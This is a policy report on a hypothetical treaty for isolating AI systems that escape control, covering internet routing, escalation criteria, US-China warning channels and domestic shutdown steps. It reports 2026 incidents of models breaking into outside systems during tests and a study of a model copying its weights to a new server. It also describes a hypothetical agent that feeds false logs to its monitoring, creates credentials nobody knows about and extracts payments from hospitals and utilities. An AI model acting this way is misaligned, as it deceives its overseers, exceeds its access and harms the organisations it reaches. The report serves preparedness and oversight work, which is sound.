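# International isolation of AI systems after a large failure, and the division of computing networks into blocs

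## What an isolation protocol is and how the networks work

Isolation means cutting an AI system, a facility or a country's networks off from others so that a failure cannot spread. An isolation protocol would be an agreement, made in advance, on when and how states do this, who gives the order, who checks that the others have complied, and how the isolation ends. It has to cover cases such as an AI system that is running in data centres in several countries and that its developer has tried and failed to stop. Governments would then have to decide what to disconnect, probably quickly and with poor information. The same buildings and cables also carry services that hospitals, banks and power companies depend on, so a cut wide enough to be safe will also disrupt those services.

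No international agreement to isolate AI systems exists, and the "Geneva isolation protocol" in this report is a hypothetical treaty. The report draws its terms from published proposals, existing law and precedents such as national internet shutdowns. Governments seem to be some way from drafting such a treaty. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that governments had no common framework for responding to AI systems that escape human control. It also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response.

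### The kind of failure in question

The main case is loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines this as a situation where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

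Isolation is useful in only part of the range the definition covers. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts the same wording in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* and concludes that if regaining control is impossible, a response plan cannot help, and only earlier preparation could have. Response plans are for cases where people can regain control, but only by accepting very large losses.

Other definitions are looser. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires only that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and includes cases where people cede control passively. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition, reproduced in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), depends on whether the human operator can still constrain the system, which leaves open the possibility that a government could do so when the operator cannot. An AI policy practitioner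 interviewed for the same paper complained that the term covers a "very wide spectrum". Read literally, it includes a chatbot that bypasses one of its guardrails.

A treaty with such a broad definition would apply every day. The stricter definition suits this subject better, but states may not know that a failure meets it until they have tried less drastic remedies. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside companies' systems. The office of Rep. Lieu, a US congressman, called these incidents warning shots, but they do not appear to meet the stricter definition.

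Gruetzemacher also describes cascades, in which many loosely connected AI systems react to one another faster than people can follow, much as trading programs do in a flash crash. A cascade can happen even if no system is working against its owner. Only some cascades would be easy to stop once somebody broke the link between the systems. The term "large failure" therefore covers both loss of control and chains of errors between systems, provided that the failure crosses borders and no single operator can stop it.

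Misuse by a person is a different problem from loss of control. When a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware, the system is doing what somebody wants, and the police can pursue that person. Bengio and colleagues therefore put malicious use in one category and malfunctions, including loss of control, in another. The two can overlap. Someone could instruct a capable system to escape oversight, or release it on purpose, and then find that nobody can regain control of it. Although this starts as misuse, the loss of control is what matters to the people deciding what to disconnect.

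In a large failure, the AI system is still running and the aim is to keep it from reaching anything else. An ordinary outage is nearly the reverse, because the service has stopped and engineers want to restore it. On 7 July 2025, for example, a fire in the Ramses Central building, a telecommunications hub in Cairo, killed four people, disrupted Egypt's internet service and suspended trading on the stock exchange. Routing data in *BGP in 2025* (2026), a yearly review from APNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, show the disturbance to four Egyptian networks. From outside, an outage and a deliberate isolation can look alike, because routes to a country vanish in both cases and the routing data do not show whether a fire or a minister's order removed them.

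### One request, from Nairobi to Dublin

The easiest way to see which parts isolation would act on is to follow a single request. Suppose a user in Nairobi types a question into an app, and the AI model that answers it runs in a data centre outside Dublin.

The app has a name for the service, such as api.example.com, but the network needs a number. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the name into the number. The phone sends the name to a resolver, a computer that an internet provider or another company runs to look up names. If the resolver has no stored answer, it first queries a root server, which supplies the address of the servers for .com. A .com server then supplies the address of the servers for example.com, and one of those returns the number.

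In practice, resolvers rarely need to query the root because they store answers and reuse them, keeping those from the root for up to two days. The organisations that run the root servers estimate in their *FAQ* that typically less than 1 per cent of queries need the root. Twelve organisations run the root under 13 identities, and the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, counts more than 1,900 server instances behind these identities around the world.

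Removing a name from DNS is a weak way to isolate a service. People who look up the name can no longer find the service, but the machine keeps running, and any program that already has its IP address can still reach it. The operators of the DNS root servers also might not help. Their stated policy is to answer queries from everyone, and they warn that they may decline or ignore requests to block a country.

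Once the phone has the number, it sends its question out in packets. They first cross the network of the user's internet provider, which is an autonomous system, meaning a network controlled by one organisation. A report of 5 December 2026 on RIPE's *routing-wg*, a mailing list for network operators, counted 79,972 autonomous systems and 1,089,146 routes. Only 11,244 of the systems carried traffic for others. The average path from the router in Japan that produced the figures ran through 4.7 networks.

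Autonomous systems find these paths with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. A router that receives an announcement compares it with the paths it already has. If the new path is better, the router adopts it and announces it to its own neighbours.

Withdrawals work the same way, except that a router which has stored another route switches to it instead of passing the withdrawal on. This matters a good deal for isolation. Say the Dublin data centre's network connects to the world through two carriers, A and B, and the Nairobi provider has learned a path through each. If carrier A withdraws its route, the Nairobi router switches to the one through carrier B. It passes on a withdrawal only if carrier B withdraws as well, because it then has no route left. This design is good at surviving accidents, and it treats a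 cut ordered by a government in the same way.

According to APNIC, there is no single authoritative view of the routing table, and every network sees a slightly different internet. So no official can disconnect the Dublin data centre by deleting its routes from a central list. Either the network that announces the data centre's addresses has to withdraw them, which can be quick, or every neighbour of that network has to refuse the route.

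A single network can also announce a large number of addresses. At the end of 2025, Amazon's main network was announcing about 155 million addresses in IPv4, the older of the two formats in use, or almost 5 per cent of all announced IPv4 addresses. Operators can withdraw smaller blocks, but a block used by an AI model may also serve other customers.

Somewhere on the way, the packets pass from one network to another, often at an exchange point, a building where many networks connect. According to the Internet Society's *IXP Tracker*, exchange points spare networks the expense of sending local traffic abroad and back. In November 2025, Packet Clearing House, which keeps a directory of exchange points, listed at least one in 161 countries and territories and none in 49 others. Kenya had three and the United States had 132. If the company that hosts the model has its own equipment at a Nairobi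 exchange point, the packets enter its private network there, and the public routing tables show little of the rest of the trip.

An exchange point is a convenient place for a government to cut connections, since many networks meet there. Exchange points also help a country's own networks stay connected afterwards. According to Packet Clearing House, a country whose international cables fail needs three things inside its borders to keep those networks connected: root name servers, name servers for its national domain, and exchange points.

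The packets then travel through undersea cables. A likely route from East Africa to Ireland runs up the Red Sea and across Egypt, where TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Map 2026* (2026) lists more than twenty cable systems. Worldwide, the map shows 694 systems and 1,893 landings, including those under construction. A landing is where a cable comes ashore and so comes within physical reach of a particular state.

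In Ireland the request arrives at a cloud region, a group of data centres in one area that a provider runs as a unit and rents out. Software there passes the question to one of many servers that hold a copy of the model. The server computes an answer and sends it back, not necessarily by the same route. If the Irish region is overloaded or down, the company may well send the next question to another country, and the user in Nairobi would not notice. This is what Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) means in practice by "no single plug to pull".

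### Why a model can run in more places than it can be trained

To train a model, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to set its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and few sites in the world can handle the training. The trained model is a set of files that costs very little to copy, and answering a question takes a small fraction of the hardware, so a company can train a model at one site and run it in a dozen regions. Compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems, therefore limits the training of new models much more than the running of existing ones.

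The developer of a closed model and its cloud hosts should know where the copies are, unless somebody has stolen one. No such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough compute can download and run it. Nobody can recall it after that. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the files down, and Bengio and colleagues think this puts off many casual users, but a determined user will find a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere. In February 2026 they estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A capability that a few companies hold today may therefore be on private machines in many countries a year from now.

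A system might also spread by copying itself. In one laboratory study, a model had the chance to copy to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights, and it did so. Bengio and colleagues thought such demonstrations were far from a system that could survive a shutdown, though they wrote before the break-ins of 2026.

### Four scales of isolation

The narrowest option is to isolate one model by stopping or cutting off every copy of it while everything else stays online. This does the least damage. For a closed model, the developer can block access and the cloud hosts can stop the servers, if they still control them. For an open-weight model, nobody has a list of the copies, so nobody can tell when all of them have been isolated.

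Isolating a facility means cutting one data centre's network links, and perhaps its power. This is technically easy. "You literally unplug a cable," the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer told Peter Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026). The other customers in the building lose their service too, and the cut only helps if there are no copies of the system elsewhere. Gruetzemacher expects an abrupt jump from closing one data centre to closing many. A failure that has spread beyond one data centre has probably reached many others, so governments are unlikely to close just two or three.

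Isolating a country means cutting the sea cables, land lines and satellite links that connect its networks to the rest of the world. A state might do this to itself to keep a failure out, or other states might do it to a country that cannot or will not stop a system on its soil. In the second case, isolation protects other countries, but the system keeps running and causing harm inside the isolated one. The engineering is similar in both cases, but the politics are very different.

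The widest option is to stop networks across the whole internet from exchanging traffic, so that each copy of the system stays where it is. Vermeer described shutting a system down globally as "an almost impossible thing to do". Gruetzemacher answers that a partial shutdown could still disrupt a system, but concedes that the system would probably keep spreading.

Isolation does not destroy an AI system at any of these scales. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Isolation removes only the networks, unless someone also cuts the electricity. A disconnected system can keep computing, and a copy on a disk stays there until somebody or something starts it again.

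### Fragmentation and blocs

A cut along national borders, even if justified, is also a form of fragmentation, in which networks, services or data can no longer work across borders. The cause can be technical, as when a route disappears, political, as when a law bars a foreign service, or commercial, as when a company stops selling in a market. Fragmentation varies in degree, and a single country can bring it on itself.

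A bloc is a group of states whose networks, cloud services, chips and AI models work together and are largely closed to other states. A country fragments the internet without belonging to a bloc if it blocks some foreign websites but still rents foreign cloud services and trains its models on imported chips.

The first claim to test is that isolation could work, meaning that states could agree on it beforehand, carry it out fast and widely enough to stop a large failure, and reconnect afterwards without having done more harm than they prevented. The second is that blocs are likely to follow, either because an emergency cut becomes a permanent border or because existing pressures are already dividing networks and computing. Either claim could be true without the other, since blocs could form without an AI failure, and states could disconnect temporarily and then return to the internet they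 had before.

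## Deciding that a failure calls for isolation and warning other states

Before anyone disconnects an AI system, someone has to decide that the failure is serious enough, and other governments have to hear about the failure while they can still act. A loss of control may look like an ordinary cyberattack in its first hours, and the people who know most about it will probably work for the company whose system failed.

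### Matching the response to the failure

Gruetzemacher divides losses of control into adversarial and accidental ones. In an adversarial case, an AI system works to undermine human control. Accidental cases include cascades between AI systems and cases where people have relied on AI for so long that they can no longer run things themselves. Breaking a link between systems may be enough to end a cascade, but an adversarial system adapts to whatever people try.

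Accidents therefore call for automatic circuit breakers that engineers set up in advance and people can reset quickly. US stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. Adversarial cases call for escalatory measures. An official deliberately authorises each one, and it stays in place until somebody verifies that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could install circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, whereas escalatory measures would need the kind of authorisation that states use for national security.

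The size of the response depends on a second scale, which sorts incidents into three classes by how much disruption to infrastructure they would justify.

| Class | Disruption justified | Response to an adversarial system | Response to an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, one facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, use of another AI system against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a human must approve |
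| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Splitting or shutting networks, denying compute, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting of national networks, emergency controls on compute |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, decoupling of infrastructure across borders |

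Most of what an isolation protocol would cover falls in Class 1. Below Class 1, a developer or a single data centre can usually act without help from another state. Class 2 goes well beyond disconnection. Gruetzemacher expects it to disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, and so would reserve it for cases where humanity is about to lose control permanently. It would need the highest political authorisation and very high confidence that the threat is real, which Gruetzemacher concedes may not be available quickly.

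The framework is not quite consistent about Class 2. Gruetzemacher lists simultaneous international shutdowns among the circuit breakers, but also writes that circuit breakers generally do not suit this class because a false alarm would do so much damage. The exception would be a breaker with an extreme threshold, for when people can no longer carry out a shutdown themselves.

Timing is also a problem. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period after a highly capable system has broken free and before it has set up spare copies. Isolation would work best then, because the system still depends on hardware that people can identify, but this is also when there is the least evidence. In slow capture, Gruetzemacher's term for the opposite extreme, institutions come to depend on AI over many years, and there is no particular day on which to disconnect anything.

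Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework. That is a large omission here, because choosing between a circuit breaker and an escalatory measure requires knowing whether the system is an adversary.

### Criteria for raising the alarm

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) covers what Gruetzemacher leaves out. They started with 27 possible criteria and kept eight. They dropped intent because an assessor can rarely determine it in the first hours and does not need it to decide whether to raise the alarm. The international health rules also apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

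An assessor applies the eight criteria in order. The first two screen out incidents that AI did not help cause and incidents in domains that existing rules exclude, such as military use. The third covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, exfiltration of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a system. Any of these requires immediate escalation, even if it has not yet harmed anyone.

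If none of them applies, the assessor checks whether recent incidents share a root cause and should count as one, and then how severe the harm is. The remaining questions are whether containment needs international coordination, whether permanent damage in one country affects others, and whether the incident was a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere. The three possible outcomes are "escalate", which means states need to coordinate; "alert", which means they should share information or offer help; and "discard".

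Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The five were a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, a flood of sexualised deepfakes, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Governments may well need to coordinate on all of these, but cutting networks would be a poor remedy for most of them. Their example of loss of control, in which a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work, was classified only as "alert". An isolation protocol would therefore need another, much higher threshold above "escalate".

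Existing laws are a worse guide, because most of them apply only after harm has occurred. Under California's SB 53, as Gomez and colleagues read it, the exfiltration of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is an event that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or destroys property worth over $1 billion. By the time a self-copying system had done that much harm, its copies could be anywhere. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

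They also found that developers are often the only people who can see a problem at the hazard stage, but that they have the least institutional incentive to report it. Even a well-drafted trigger does not help if developers withhold the data.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a different method, borrowed from intelligence agencies. Analysts first list indicators, which are behaviours that could in theory signal a loss of control. They then look for indications, which are documented evidence that those behaviours are happening. The institute lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals the designers did not intend, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

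The indicators determine a warning level. Level 0 is normal operation. At Level 1 the behaviours appear only in research or controlled tests, at Level 2 they appear sporadically in real use, and at Level 3 they form a consistent pattern across deployments. Level 4 is marked by widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5 the means of control have failed and few options for containment remain. Isolation would come too late if states waited for Level 5, so they would have to prepare for it by Level 4.

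This method is good at tracking slow changes in background risk. The levels mostly measure how common a behaviour is, so they depend on the institute's expectation that loss of control will emerge gradually. A single very capable system in its first hours outside anyone's control might count as Level 2, an isolated incident in real use. The criteria of Gomez and colleagues would call for escalating the same case at once. States could reasonably use the institute's levels to decide how alert to be, and a test applied to each incident to decide when to act.

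### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 four developers reported or confirmed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment.

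An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

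None of these cases would have justified isolation beyond the test environment. No developer seems to have tried and failed to stop a model, so the cases are Class 0 at most on Gruetzemacher's scale. The useful measure was separating the test machines from the internet, and that separation should have been in place from the start.

It is less clear whether the cases should have set off an international warning. Gomez and colleagues' criteria call for immediate escalation when a developer loses control. The break-ins probably qualify if that includes a model acting outside its test environment without its developer's knowledge. If it means that the developer cannot stop the model, they were near misses and deserve an "alert". The second reading fits better with how Gomez and colleagues treated the coding agent. Their criterion for shared root causes would also group Anthropic's four incidents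 together, which is sensible, but the incidents were minor and sharing a cause does not make them more serious.

The warning levels fit these cases badly. The behaviour occurred in tests, which suggests Level 1, but it reached real organisations and recurred at several companies, which looks more like Level 3. Anyone adapting the levels for a treaty would have to specify which level applies when behaviour in a test reaches the real world.

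Attribution was easy in these cases because the developers came forward. A victim that finds an intruder on its network may not be able to tell whether a person or a stray model is responsible.

### An exercise without a known attacker

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that tested what happens when nobody comes forward. The runs were held over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played the senior US officials who advise the president on national security. Of the 50 participants across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

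In the first turn, participants learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, briefers told them that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through digital systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate.

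In the first turn the participants could not determine whether China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or somebody else was behind the attack, and their preferred responses to these cases conflicted, because a government could hardly mobilise against China while asking it to help disconnect data centres. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

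They also wanted to know whether the attack was an accident or deliberate, whether more attacks would follow, and which systems the government could shut down. They doubted the government could carry out a wide shutdown.

The participants called measures that made sense whoever was responsible "no-regret" options. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Some isolation can therefore begin before anyone has identified the attacker, which is encouraging for a protocol, but this does not apply to wider cuts that need Chinese cooperation.

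The exercise probably understates the difficulty. In the second turn, after only a week, the briefers simply told everyone that the attackers were AI agents. In a real case the evidence might stay ambiguous for longer, and governments might believe different accounts of what happened.

### When a cut is worth its cost

A government that is unsure what it faces can still reason about whether to act. Let L be the loss if the failure is as bad as people fear, and p the probability that it is. Let e be the share of L that isolation would avert, and C the loss that isolation itself would cause, including harm to people who depend on the services that go down.

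Without isolation, the expected loss is p × L. With isolation, states pay C for certain and still expect to lose p × (1 − e) × L. Isolation is the better choice when the loss it averts is larger than its cost:

p × e × L > C

As a hypothetical example, if the feared loss (L) is $2 trillion and isolation would avert 30 per cent of it (e), then e × L is $600 billion. If isolation would cost $60 billion, states should isolate when they think the probability (p) that the failure is as bad as feared is more than 60/600, or 10 per cent.

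Officials need much less evidence to justify a narrower cut. If isolating a few data centres would cost $300 million and avert only 2 per cent of the same loss, the threshold would be 0.75 per cent. This is a reason to prepare small cuts that officials can order early, and it supports Gruetzemacher's idea of a ladder of measures.

Delay raises the threshold, because isolation prevents less of the loss once copies have spread. Suppose officials start with p at 0.08, just under the threshold of 0.1, and spend a day investigating. The evidence gets worse and p rises to 0.2. Over the same day, the share of the loss that isolation would prevent falls from 30 to 10 per cent, so the threshold rises to 0.3. Isolation is still not justified, because p remains below the threshold.

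The rule fails if the feared loss is human extinction, which has no agreed value. If L were a thousand times larger, the threshold in the main example would fall to 0.01 per cent, and almost any alarm would justify cutting the internet. The rule also treats each decision as if it were the only one, although a few unnecessary cuts would make states less willing to take part in the next.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5 per cent probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. That is a sensible threshold for spending money on preparation, but the threshold for disconnecting anyone is a separate question.

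### Why most alarms would be false

The rule needs a value for p, and an alarm provides less information than one might expect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one incident in 1,000 is a true large failure. The monitoring system detects 95 per cent of these but also raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the other incidents.

Out of 100,000 incidents, 100 are true and the system detects 95 of them. The other 99,900 produce 1,998 false alarms. So 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5 per cent, are true.

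A single alarm therefore leaves p at about 4.5 per cent, less than half the 10 per cent needed to justify the $60 billion cut. That alarm would justify a cut that averted the same share of the loss and cost less than about $27 billion. For one alarm to justify the $60 billion cut, engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to below 0.9 per cent.

Confirmation from a second detector helps far more. If it is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, p rises to about 69 per cent. But independence is hard to achieve. Two monitors that use the same developer's logs will tend to make the same mistakes, and a system that hides its behaviour from one may well hide it from both. Confirmation from another country, based on different data, would be worth more.

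The arithmetic is also a reason to automate some stops and not others. A circuit breaker that causes little disruption and resets within minutes can be worth having even if it trips needlessly many times. An automatic breaker on international links would mostly respond to false alarms, and each one would cause a lot of disruption.

Nobody knows the base rate. Gomez and colleagues note that there are still too few recorded AI incidents to establish reliable baselines for ongoing harms, and catastrophic failures are rarer still. Officials would have to choose a starting probability by judgement, and those in different countries would choose different ones.

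### How states warn each other now

A treaty already covers how states report nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours about the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, and workers at a Swedish power station raised the alarm in the West two days later when they noticed the radiation. Later that year states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It obliges a country to notify "forthwith" the International Atomic Energy Agency and any states the accident may affect, and to give the time, place and nature of the accident. Each party also names an authority and a point of contact available at all hours.

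The duty to warn other states of a nuclear accident applies as soon as a release across a border is likely, even if no one has been hurt. But the country where the accident happens is the first to judge whether it could affect others, and a government that wants to hide the accident may understate the danger. Neighbours can limit this by measuring radiation themselves. They would have no comparable signal to measure if an AI system were copying itself between data centres, so they would depend much more on being told.

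The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on the spread of disease, handle uncertain cases better. For a few diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new forms of human influenza, a country must always report even a single case. Gomez and colleagues modelled their third criterion on this list. For other events, officials answer four questions: whether the event seriously affects public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it may spread across borders, and whether it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO.

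Under the International Health Regulations, a country has 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 to notify the World Health Organization. Three days would be too long for a software failure, but the approach could transfer, with a short list of events that states must always report and a simple test for the rest. The fourth question in the health test is whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions, and the equivalent for AI is whether other states are likely to disconnect the country once they find out.

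### The channel between the United States and China

The closest thing to a warning system for AI failures is an agreement between Washington and Beijing. In September 2026, officials from the two countries held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two leaders had signed no formal agreement on AI, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line.

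On 26 September both governments published statements. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that they would set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue, with the next round in November. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Such communications could matter if one side mistook an AI failure for an attack.

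On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of 17 November, EconoTimes had found nothing in the governments' statements about who would staff the channel, which incidents either side had to report, or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

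Little information about the November dialogue is public. Presidents Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

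Afterwards, Bessent reported one agreement on AI, that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving it. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the Reuters account of his remarks carried by AsiaOne, does not mention the incident channel. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or any operating rules for the channel. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

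Governments have committed to the channel, but there is no public evidence that it is ready to use. Even a working channel would face the problem from the RAND exercise. If Beijing called to say that a system had escaped from a Chinese laboratory and was attacking American networks by accident, Washington would know that a government behind a deliberate attack would have good reason to say the same. It would want evidence it could check, such as the addresses the system was using or a sample of its code, but Beijing might regard those as secrets. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even that.

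### Sending a warning when the network is down

Email, video calls and most phone calls now use the same cables and routers that isolation would disconnect, so a government that isolates its networks before warning other states may be unable to warn them afterwards. The simplest remedy is to send the warning first, but a state that finds an AI system spreading through its networks may not want to wait, and in some failures the links will go down before anyone decides to cut them.

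The United States and the Soviet Union set up a crisis hotline in 1963. It used teleprinters on a dedicated cable circuit, with a radio link as a backup. A channel for AI incidents would need something similar. Shortwave radio can carry a short message between continents without cables. Satellite phones are another option, although many of their calls pass through ground stations that depend on ordinary networks. Embassies have their own radios and staff who can carry a message across town. Participants in the exercise by Smith and colleagues also wanted secure communications and backup systems. Kelly and colleagues' institute has a project called CATALINK to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict.

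The receiver also has to know that the message is genuine. AI systems can imitate a minister's voice, and a system could send false warnings or reassurances to divide its opponents. Officials would need codes exchanged in person beforehand and kept off any networked computer. They would also need to test the channel regularly with the staff who would use it overnight.

States also have to decide how to interpret a loss of contact. Gruetzemacher suggests that protocols may be needed for defaulting to the most drastic shutdown, without further orders, if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. This would help if a hostile system had cut the lines. However, a fire like the one in Cairo in 2025 can also cut a country's connections, and such accidents are much more common than escaped AI systems. If every lost connection counted as an alarm, nearly all the alarms would be false.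 It would be safer to schedule regular check-ins over at least two unrelated channels, such as shortwave radio and an embassy, and to treat a missed check-in on one as a reason to try another.

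## Stopping an AI system inside one country

A government that receives a warning has to act through its own officials, companies and courts. Even if an international agreement required it to shut down an AI system, someone in the country would still have to find the machines and have the authority to stop them. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped system fast enough.

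One proposal arranges the possible responses in six steps, with cutting the electricity last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | The developer, or the firm that deploys the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and revoking credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system holds passwords, tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
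| 3. Shutting down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on hardware the developer does not control |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | The data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Carriers, exchange points, the operator of the building | Officials must reach many private parties, one missed path is a problem, and the laws are ill-suited or untested |
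| 6. Cutting grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses compute abroad |

Cutting the power matters only if the earlier steps have failed. They may fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer, or because people do not agree in time that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable hostile system could cause any of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people in charge.

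The steps are therefore not independent safeguards. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of the first five has a 20 per cent chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all five would fail about 0.03 per cent of the time. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance that the system corrupts the evidence all five depend on, the chance that all five fail is at least 5 per cent, more than 150 times higher.

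### An agent in leased data-centre space

In a catastrophe, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, so Colgan and colleagues chose a less extreme example, a moderately capable agent on identifiable hardware.

A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model from a leading developer and fine-tunes it (trains it further) for commercial cyber operations. It runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, where many customers rent space and power. Over several weeks the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments that it presents as consulting fees.

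The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent supplies it with false logs. Nobody can revoke all the agent's credentials because it has created new ones under the firm's verified billing account and no complete list exists. The developer cannot shut the agent down because its licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the fine-tuned agent or the hardware.

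So the first three steps have failed before any official gets involved. The building's operator could probably disconnect the tenant within minutes, but the tenant has a contract, pays its bills and has records that look normal, and it could sue if the alarm turned out to be false. The operator may well ask for a court order before acting.

The example is also fairly favorable to the authorities, because the agent stays in one place. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up on other hardware faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

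### What developers can stop themselves

The break-ins of 2026 showed how easily monitoring can fail. OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic found its own cases, the earliest from April, only when disclosure of the OpenAI case prompted it to look.

OpenAI has since changed its procedures, citing its models' break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, August 2026). SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes stricter isolation and a system that inspects tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

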